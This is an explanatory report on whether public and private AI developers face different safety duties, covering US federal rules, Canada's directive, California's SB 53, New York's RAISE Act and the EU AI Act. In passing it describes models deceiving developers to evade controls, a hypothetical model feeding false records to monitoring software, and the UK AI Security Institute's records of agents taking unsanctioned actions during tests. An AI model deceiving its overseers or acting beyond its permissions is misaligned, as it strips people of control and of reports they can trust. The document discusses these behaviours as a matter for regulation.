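# Should Public-Sector and Private AI Developers Face Different Safety Duties?

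## What counts as a safety duty, and who is a public or a private developer?

AI safety duties are legal obligations on people and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. They include studying what harm a system could do, disclosing its known risks, and telling an authority when something goes wrong.

Whether public and private developers have the same safety duties depends on the jurisdiction. US federal agencies must document the risks of AI that weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety, under rules that do not apply to private companies. California's law on the most advanced models applies to their developers, nearly all of them companies, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. The European Union's AI Act puts largely the same obligations on public authorities and companies.

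People give several reasons for treating public and private AI developers differently. Governments can tax, jail and deport people, so perhaps they need tighter rules than anyone else. Looser rules may be enough for companies because they can lose customers and investors. But a handful of companies hold the most capable systems, which may be a reason to watch those companies most closely. Testing these arguments first requires defining "safety duty", "developer" and "public", because each term can mean several things.

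### The three duties

An impact assessment is a documented study of the harm a system could do, made before or during its use. US federal rules require one for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also give information about pre-launch testing, monitoring and appeals, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). NASA did impact assessments for all of its AI uses. It had first marked three as potentially high-impact but concluded after study that they did not meet the criteria, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

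The label matters because agencies had until April 2026 to bring certain high-impact uses into line with minimum risk practices or end them. But agencies have some room to avoid the label. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the data, told FedScoop that many had done so by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test Wirtschafter called "extremely narrow".

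A transparency duty is a legal duty to publish or hand over information about a system, its risks or its safeguards. California's SB 53, printed in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains a typical example. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. California and New York law both set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report listing its languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophe here is, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers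 may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why. Large developers must also give California's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, regular summaries of the risks from using their own models in-house.

Incident reporting is the duty to tell an authority about specified events after they happen. SB 53 calls these events "critical safety incidents". They include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also include cases, even without injury, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If engineers discovered on 1 March that a model had been feeding false records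 to the company's monitoring software in this way, the company would have until 16 March to report it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the limit would be 24 hours.

The choice of reportable harms affects the two sectors differently. The EU definition of a "serious incident", in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A benefits system that unlawfully discriminates could therefore produce a serious incident in Europe, but the Californian list would not cover it. Rights violations are the classic danger of AI in government offices, and mass-casualty events are the classic worry about frontier models, so a list of reportable events is good evidence of whose failures the drafters had in mind.

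### Building a model and using one

A developer trains or substantially modifies an AI model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. Many organisations are both.

The split between provider and deployer duties follows what each party knows. The US Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact AI uses for 2025, including summarising clinical data, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The seller of such a tool knows how the model performed in testing, but only the department using it knows which clinicians rely on the summaries and what happens to a patient when one is wrong. Regulation tends to reflect this difference. As *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) describes it, rules have providers disclose, test and document, while deployers organise oversight, monitor use and keep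 evidence.

Most duties on governments apply to deployment, while most frontier duties apply to development. Outside the few places with frontier-specific laws, there are few duties on development. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The binding duties it did find fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms that already had a regulator.

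A fair comparison between the sectors is between public and private deployers, or between public and private developers. A ministry that must assess its fraud-detection software is deploying AI, while a company that must publish a safety plan for a frontier model is developing it, so their duties may differ for reasons unrelated to ownership.

Legal definitions add to the confusion. In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that keeps a new model for its own staff doesn't yet owe a transparency report, though it must still report critical safety incidents. The EU term "provider" covers a body that has someone else build a system and then releases it under its own name, as well as a public authority that builds a system purely for its own use. On the most natural reading of SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used the 10^26 operations,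 so an agency that lightly retrains a purchased model would fall outside the law.

Some public bodies fit neither role neatly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests companies' models for the government. In July 2026 it published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during such tests. Schwab and colleagues note that it recorded nineteen of these events across ten evaluation runs.

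### From ministry to company

A public developer is a government body, or an organisation a government owns or controls, that trains or substantially modifies a model. A private developer is a company or other non-governmental organisation that does the same. Some arrangements fall between the two.

| Body | Owner | Employer of the staff | Main source of money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry or department | Government | Government | Taxes | US Department of Veterans Affairs |
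| Military service | Government | Government | Taxes | US Air Force |
| Contractor-run laboratory | Government | Contractor | Taxes | Los Alamos |
| State-owned company | Government, wholly or by majority | The company | Customers | Swisscom |
| Public university | The state, often through a separate legal body | The university | Public funds, grants, fees | ETH Zurich |
| Company under government contract | Private shareholders | The company | Government, for the contracted work | Palantir |
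| Ordinary company | Private shareholders | The company | Customers and investors | A start-up that sells only to other firms |

The first two rows have identical answers, but the law often treats them differently through a carve-out, a clause that exempts a body, activity or purpose from a law that would otherwise cover it. For example, civilian US agencies must list their AI uses in a public inventory, but Government Executive reports that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to.

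Contractor-run laboratories are the strangest case, and they matter because the United States does much of its most sensitive science in them. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for example, designs nuclear weapons on a site owned by the Department of Energy. But roughly 13,200 of its about 14,150 workers are employed by a company, Triad National Security, according to the laboratory's *About the Lab*. The federal government pays for nearly everything, and the laboratory's annual budget reached $5.28 billion in fiscal 2025, according to its *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026).

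Triad is hard to classify as public or private. Two of the three partners in this nominally private contractor are the governing boards of state universities, the University of California and Texas A&M University. The third is Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit. The contract also lists six for-profit companies as team members, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Team Triad* (2021).

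The laboratory continues to operate when its contractor changes. When Triad won the contract in 2018, the government kept the previous operator on for a four-month transition to provide stability for the existing workforce, according to the Department of Energy (2019). Triad's contract runs to October 2028.

The management and operating (M&O) contract dates from the Manhattan Project, when the army wanted leading scientists and industrial managers quickly. Congress continued the model in peacetime through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and keeps the controls it needs over security, safety and spending, while the contractor handles daily operations. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists sixteen national laboratories under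 such contracts. Stanford University runs one, a Honeywell subsidiary runs another, and Battelle has held the contract for a third since 1965.

Some of these sites have powerful computers. In 2025, Argonne, near Chicago, deployed Aurora, one of the first exascale supercomputers (machines that perform a billion billion operations a second), according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. A federal office oversees the contractor there. Its staff do some checks alone and others jointly with the contractor, and they rely heavily on the contractor's own assurance system, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Contract Management*.

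A model trained at such a laboratory would be publicly owned but built by private-sector staff. It makes sense to count the laboratory as a public developer because the government owns it and directs its work, although a court might well treat the contractor as the legally responsible party.

### What sets a duty off

Every duty needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes triggers based on the organisation that develops the AI, the use someone makes of it, and the properties of the model, and favours those based on the organisation. Actual laws combine these triggers. The US rules on high-impact AI depend on both organisation and use, since they cover only certain uses by federal agencies. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and adds heavier duties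 for developers with higher revenue.

Legislators would prefer to base frontier duties on what a model can do, but capability is hard to measure in advance, so they count training operations instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan show that this count can be a poor measure of capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and a far smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this type also improve when they get more computing time per question, which a count of training operations leaves out. SB 53 partly addresses the problem by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its count, and it requires a yearly review of the definitions.

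Whether a safety duty treats public and private developers differently depends largely on what triggers it. A duty triggered by what a model can do or how someone uses it applies to ministries and companies alike, unless the law exempts one of them. A duty triggered by the developer's organisational characteristics can single out one sector, either explicitly, as the federal rules do, or by accident. For example, a threshold of $500 million in gross revenue works for companies, but a ministry is funded by appropriations and may have little or no revenue, however much it spends on AI. Annual spending on AI research or computing, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a threshold, would be far easier to apply to public bodies.

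### Who builds the models now

Companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models. Governments mainly buy, test and adapt them. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully operational US federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for 102 entries in the 2025 federal AI inventory.

Publicly built models do exist. The best known is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed with the national supercomputing centre. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) gives the size of the larger version as 70 billion parameters, and AIhub's *Apertus* (2025) puts its training text at 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives

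6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a sixteenth of the Californian threshold. The developers are not aiming for the frontier either. When they released version 1.5 in July 2026, the project's technical lead said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", as CSCS (2026) reported. The canton of Ticino uses the model to translate sensitive documents, so there both developer and deployer are public.

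In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO, the education and research IT cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute began developing GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model, in 2023. They train it only on data whose owners have given permission, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). Selected partners have been testing a first version since February 2026. A public version is expected at the end of the year, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*.

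A public-sector frontier model therefore remains hypothetical, as far as the open record shows. It is plausible, though, because the US government's Genesis Mission aims to build scientific AI across the national laboratories.

### The duty and the enforcer

Arguments about public and private developers often confuse whether their duties should differ with whether their enforcers should. The EU treats these as separate questions. *Recital 23* of the EU AI Act states that the Act also applies to the EU's own institutions when they provide or deploy AI. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the Act for those institutions, while national authorities enforce it for everyone else.

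An older American example comes from nuclear and worker safety. Most federal facilities must meet the standards of outside regulators, but the Department of Energy regulates itself and inspects its own facilities. The department maintained that its standards mostly matched or exceeded the national ones. GAO, Congress's audit office, was unpersuaded, and its *Department of Energy* (2003) repeats the office's view that external regulators would be more cost-effective, partly because they were more independent.

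Sovereign immunity complicates enforcement further. Under this rule, nobody can sue or penalise a government unless it has consented by law. The US Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, for instance, allows many negligence claims over the acts of federal employees, but not over officials' policy judgments. Laboratory contractors share only part of the government's protection. A statute can therefore impose the same duty on a ministry and a company but expose only the company to a fine. Someone who thinks governments face too little accountability might want heavier duties on them, but might equally want an outside inspector or a waiver of immunity, neither of which requires changing the duty.

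## Which rules ask more of governments than of companies?

Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom all have AI rules that bind government departments but not companies. In each country the executive branch wrote the rules for its own staff. Rules for companies usually need new legislation, which takes years and can fail. Governments may therefore have more duties partly because they were easier to regulate, whether or not they were thought more dangerous.

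Europe treats the two sectors more evenly. A human rights treaty applies fully to public authorities but lets states choose how to deal with companies. The EU AI Act places a few extra obligations on public bodies that use high-risk systems.

### Canada's directive

The most detailed rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department must follow the directive when it uses software to make, or help an official make, a decision that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The software need not be AI. Simple rule-based programs count if they replace or assist human judgment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers a tool that filters job applicants' CVs and one that only summarises a claimant's file for the official who decides,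 but not a chatbot that points people to the right government website.

Before launching such a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes this as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, most of them for the data the system uses and its likely effects on people, and the mitigation questions are worth up to 77. A department can deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final percentage determines which of four impact levels applies to the system.

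Suppose a system for sorting benefit claims scores 96 out of 169 for risk, or 57%, which makes it Level III. The score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II only if the department has at least 62 mitigation points.

That one point matters because the level determines what else the department must do. The main differences in the version of the directive in force in 2024, which the government has since revised, were as follows.

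| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

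From Level II upwards, the department must also tell people that it is using an automated system. At the higher levels it must explain the decision to anyone it refuses a benefit or service.

Departments must publish the final assessment on a government website, in English and French, along with either the full expert review or a plain-language summary. They must also publish information on how well the system is working. Some of the duties affect suppliers indirectly. When a department uses proprietary software, it must make sure the government keeps the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it.

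The scoring instructions tell officials to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that knows little about a system it has bought could therefore get a lower risk score than one that has studied the same system closely.

Expert reviewers should catch some of these errors. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the answers against the evidence and not to continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. A system that scores low enough for Level I gets no expert review, so people outside the department may never discover that its score was too low.

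About 97 federal institutions are subject to the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, the tax authority, is exempt because of the statute that created it. The Canadian Armed Forces are also exempt, though the Department of National Defence is not. The directive excludes national security systems, but the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. Research is exempt until its results affect real people, and then even a small pilot must comply. Systems that predate April 2020 are exempt unless a department significantly modifies them.

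The government enforces the directive internally. The secretariat oversees compliance, and the Treasury Board decides the consequences of a breach. The directive gives no external regulator the power to inspect a department's system or fine the department.

### The Canadian bill for companies

Canada's government also tried to regulate companies, through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27. According to a Library of Parliament summary, anyone responsible for a "high-impact" system, a category that later regulations would have defined, would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. Companies would also have had to publish a plain-language description of each such system, and tell the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused or was likely to cause material harm.

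AIDA was in some ways stricter than the directive. For example, the 2024 text of the directive does not require notifying anyone of harm. AIDA would also have let the minister order a company suspected of breaking the rules to undergo an independent audit, and order a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Regulations could have added financial penalties.

AIDA excluded government institutions. It also excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. A company building AI under the defence minister's control would also have been exempt. If the bill had passed, departments and companies would have had separate rules, and much of defence and intelligence would have fallen outside both.

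The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 (DLA Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025). The government returned to the subject in June 2026 with moves that included a new AI strategy, a social media bill and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*, 2026). Bill C-34, on online safety, would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have plans for handling conversations about self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). The privacy bill, *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), covers personal information that organisations handle in the course of commercial activities.

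Neither bill is a general AI law like AIDA, so no federal AI statute requires a private employer that screens job applicants with AI to publish an assessment of the tool. A federal department using identical software must publish one. This difference is largely accidental, because the government intended to regulate both but needed Parliament to bind companies, whereas it could bind departments by itself.

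### The US memo on high-impact AI

The closest US equivalent is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memo usually known as M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, which includes uses with significant effects on, for example, civil rights, access to housing or credit, human health or critical infrastructure. The memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, controlling the movement of robots that could seriously injure someone, and designing hazardous biological agents. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must say so in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

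The US memo covers more types of harm than the Canadian directive, but it requires a closer link between the AI and the decision. The directive applies to software that contributes to a decision about someone, while the memo applies only if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The directive therefore clearly covers a tool that summarises a claimant's file for an official, but the memo might not.

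An agency with a high-impact system must:

- test it before launch and complete an impact assessment;
- monitor it in use and train the staff who operate it;
- make sure that humans oversee it and can intervene;
- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

If the agency can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI.

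The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, describe the quality of the data, and consider effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies often can't see inside the products they buy, but they can test them by sending queries and studying the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back.

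The chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system by finding in writing that the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and each waiver needs a new certification every year. The officer can also exempt a small, short pilot from the minimum practices. This arrangement is awkward because the chief AI officer's job also includes promoting the use of AI.

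Publication is the main check on waivers. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, and of each decision that a listed use isn't high-impact, with reasons, to the extent that law and government policy allow. The text in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) also requires them to publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036. But they don't have to publish their impact assessments, which would be online in Canada, so the public can learn that an agency waived a safeguard without being able to read its study of what might go wrong.

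The exemptions are broad:

- The memo does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system, and the minimum practices do not apply to the intelligence agencies.
- It exempts basic and applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency.
- Its definition of "agency", taken from an older statute, leaves out government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories engaged in defence research. That excludes most of the national laboratories.

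The last exemption may be narrower than it looks, because the memo covers AI developed "on behalf of" an agency. If a laboratory built a fraud detector for the Department of Energy, the department's duties might apply even though the laboratory is not an agency.

The memo is also easy to change. Congress required guidance of this kind in 2020 but left much of the content to the White House, and M-25-21 replaced a memo that the previous administration had issued a year earlier. By its own terms, M-25-21 creates no rights for the public. Someone wrongly refused a benefit could use whatever appeal the agency offers, but probably couldn't sue just because the agency had skipped the impact assessment.

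### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, including by assessing risks and giving people remedies.

Article 3 requires states to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. States must also address the risks from other private actors, but they can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those actors directly or take "other appropriate measures". Each state must declare which it has chosen.

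Three parties had made declarations on how they will address private actors by June 2026, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same by implementing the AI Act, and adds that other EU laws may contribute. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them in its declaration.

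Article 3 therefore allows different treatment of governments and companies but doesn't require it. Norway would apply the same principles to a company and a ministry. Ukraine has kept more freedom to treat them differently. The EU's promise may change little in practice, because it relies on an act that already binds companies.

The treaty was not in force in June 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Nineteen states had signed but not ratified it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

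Even if it enters into force, the treaty would not cover all public-sector AI. It excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use.

### Extra duties on public bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives public bodies two extra duties when they deploy certain high-risk AI. The high-risk list includes systems for recruiting staff, marking exams, assessing benefit claims and helping the police.

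Article 27 requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a system. The body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. It must explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national regulator.

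This assessment duty applies to public bodies and also to private organisations that provide public services, lenders that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to set prices for life and health cover. All of these deployers have power over things that people can't easily do without. Basing the duty on that power is more principled than basing it on ownership, since a private hospital can harm a patient as much as a public one can. The duty does not cover AI used to run critical infrastructure.

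The other duty, in Article 49, comes closer to applying only to the public sector. Public authorities, and those acting for them, must register their use of a high-risk system in an EU database and include a summary of the rights assessment. A private bank must send its assessment to the regulator but doesn't have to register its use of the system. In policing, migration and border control, registration does less for openness because the entries go into a section the public can't see.

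Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 treats older systems differently depending on who uses them. A high-risk system already in use when the rules begin is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, so a company could in principle keep an old system outside the rules indefinitely. But if the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

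### How common are such rules?

The United Kingdom has a lighter version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. It requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record explains what the tool does, what data it uses and how humans oversee it. The standard is government policy, not statute, and companies face no equivalent requirement. Colombia's Joint Directive 007 of 2025 also concerns the transparency of algorithms in public bodies.

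Most governments have nothing comparable. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions using data up to September 2025. About 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but fewer than one in five of the 135 (at most 26) required disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. Only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies. The index describes this pattern as governments regulating AI transparency without disclosing their own use of AI.

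Rules also have little effect if they aren't implemented. Where countries had active frameworks, Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases. The index assesses national governance, not company conduct, so it can't show whether companies are more open than governments. It does show that Canada is unusual in publishing its assessments.

### What these duties leave out

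Nearly all these duties concern decisions about individuals. When software influences a decision on a visa or benefit application, for example, the law entitles the applicant to a notice, an explanation or an appeal. The US memo also covers physical dangers, but its duties still depend on a particular use. These rules are therefore a poor fit for a public body that trains a frontier model.

If a government research centre had trained such a model and was still testing it, the Canadian directive would not apply, because it exempts research and test environments. M-25-21 would not apply either, unless the centre was developing the model for a particular agency use. The two extra duties in the EU AI Act fall on deployers of high-risk systems, and the centre would not be using the model for any of the listed purposes. It could keep the model on its own computers for a year without having to do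 an assessment under any of these rules.

Yet serious failures can happen in that year. Someone could steal the model's weights, or the model could get around its developer's controls. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions by AI agents, all of which occurred during testing. A duty that begins when an official uses AI to decide a claim comes too late to prevent failures like these.

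Launching the model would close only part of the gap. Suppose the centre releases it and someone uses it to help plan a chemical attack. No agency has made a decision about anyone, so there is nothing to explain or appeal. The assessments also use the wrong questions for this kind of danger. Canada's risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. They suit a tool that might wrongly refuse someone a pension. A frontier developer needs to know what the model could help people do, how well its safeguards resist misuse, and whether anyone could steal it.

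M-25-21 contains one duty specifically for agencies that build AI. They must share their custom-developed code, including model weights, across the federal government and, where practicable, publish it as open source. They can refuse if sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security or public safety. The rule saves taxpayers money when the model sorts the post, but the exception would matter far more than the rule for a frontier model, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The memo does not require an outside body to check the agency's judgment of that risk before publication.

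## Which rules ask more of companies than of governments?

California and New York regulate dangers that most rules for government departments don't cover, such as stolen model weights, models that help people build weapons, and models that escape their developers' control. Both states wrote their laws with companies in mind. New York's law leaves out government bodies almost entirely, while several clauses in California's would leave a public developer with few duties.

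The EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses, whoever carries them out. The US government has asked companies for early access to their models, and in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two of its models. The government has announced no similar process for models it might build itself.

### What California asks of frontier developers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its central requirement is that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue write, publish and follow a safety plan, or "frontier AI framework". The plan must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models in-house. The company must review the plan every year. If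 it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company decides what the plan contains. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standards. But the state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, so vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones.

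The duty with the weakest public-sector equivalent is the confidential summary of in-house risks that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. The committee lists both among the provisions that legislators cut or weakened in response to opponents, including several technology and business associations.

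### Where SB 53 favours governments

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Suppose the US military used a company's model to attack an enemy's power grid without meaningful human supervision, and did over $1 billion of damage. If the operation was lawful, the company's safety plan would not have to address that risk. The law does not explain how a developer should judge in advance whether a federal operation is lawful.

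The exclusion applies to a type of risk, not to a type of developer, so it doesn't formally exempt a federal agency that trains a model. It would still remove most of what the law requires of the agency, because the safety plan, the risk summaries and the ban on misleading statements all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. If training and testing the model were lawful federal activities, the agency might have almost nothing left to assess. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply if the model escaped the agency's control, because a court might not regard the model's later behaviour as a government activity, even if the training and testing were lawful.

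**Federal contracts.** SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, according to the text in AGORA. If a contract for a classified model barred the company from disclosing the model's intended uses, the company could leave them out of its transparency report. It would still have to publish a safety plan for its other models. The clause isn't limited to defence work, so a contract with the Department of Education could have the same effect, but it doesn't cover contracts with California's own government.

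This clause mainly helps companies, but it lets a federal customer decide how much the state learns. The agency and the company write the contract together, and the clause does not require anyone else to check whether the secrecy is necessary. The word "strictly" should limit the harm, since a company could not rely on a contract that only made compliance inconvenient.

SB 53 requires safety plans and risk summaries only from developers with gross revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, and only those developers can be fined under it. A smaller developer must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. Employees of a smaller developer who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger.

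Under the $500 million revenue test, a tax-funded research centre could count as small and get relief, as could a start-up with rich investors and few customers. But the test wouldn't help every public body. The University of California takes in far more than $500 million a year, much of it from its hospitals, so it would count as large if the law covered it.

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained or started training a frontier model, but it does not define "person". California courts have not automatically read the word to include public bodies. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under California's False Claims Act, although charter school operators were. The court considered that statute's wording and purpose, and whether applying it to school districts would interfere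 with their sovereign powers.

Under that approach, a court could read SB 53 as either covering public developers or excluding them. Having to publish a report would hardly stop a state university from governing itself, and the law has no exemption for academic research. But the legislature's findings discuss sparing "smaller companies", and the contract clause treats "a federal government entity" and "a frontier developer" as separate parties, so a court could reasonably conclude that legislators were thinking only of private developers.

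Whether "person" includes government bodies matters most for California's own institutions, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress agrees. A federal agency would therefore have a strong defence even if "person" included it. SB 53 also sets out plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to be housed at the University of California if possible. The law does not exempt the cluster's users, so a company that trained a frontier model there would have its usual duties.

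### New York's clearer exclusion

New York's RAISE Act more clearly excludes government bodies. It defines a person by listing individuals and various kinds of private organisation, ending with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is also nongovernmental. A state department that trained a frontier model would therefore not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under the law.

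It is less clear whether the list covers state-owned companies. It includes companies and corporations, but a corporation that a government owns and controls may not be "nongovernmental". A private company working with a ministry on a joint project would still be covered, because it remains a "person".

The definition and exceptions described here are in the enacted law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amending bill, S 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The text of S 8828 published by the New York State Senate repeals and replaces the original article, and it contains both provisions. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

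Much of the new text came from California. Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with the bill's sponsor, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The two states now have the same revenue threshold, safety plan requirements and exclusion of lawful federal activity. New York's list of exceptions doesn't mention federal contracts.

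It does contain two exceptions that California lacks:

- Accredited colleges and universities in New York are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.
- Empire AI, which MultiState describes as a consortium of public and private AI researchers, is exempt altogether, as is a related institute.

The university exemption depends on what the university is doing. It applies equally to public and private universities in New York, and either could lose it by selling access to a frontier model. A university in another state gets no exemption under this clause, even if people in New York use its model.

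Empire AI's exemption is broader because it isn't limited to research. If the consortium trained a model above the threshold and released it to the public, it would not have to file transparency or incident reports with New York. Legislators may have added the exemption because a consortium with private members could otherwise count as a nongovernmental organisation.

New York imposes some duties on companies that California doesn't. A large developer must file a statement identifying its main owners, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. It also needs the regulator's agreement to report on in-house risks less often than every three months. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The drafters clearly had companies in mind, since the ownership rules distinguish between privately held and publicly traded developers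 but have no category for government-owned ones.

### Military and national security AI in Europe

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exemption therefore covers a company building a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself. It still mainly benefits governments and their suppliers, because few other organisations have such purposes.

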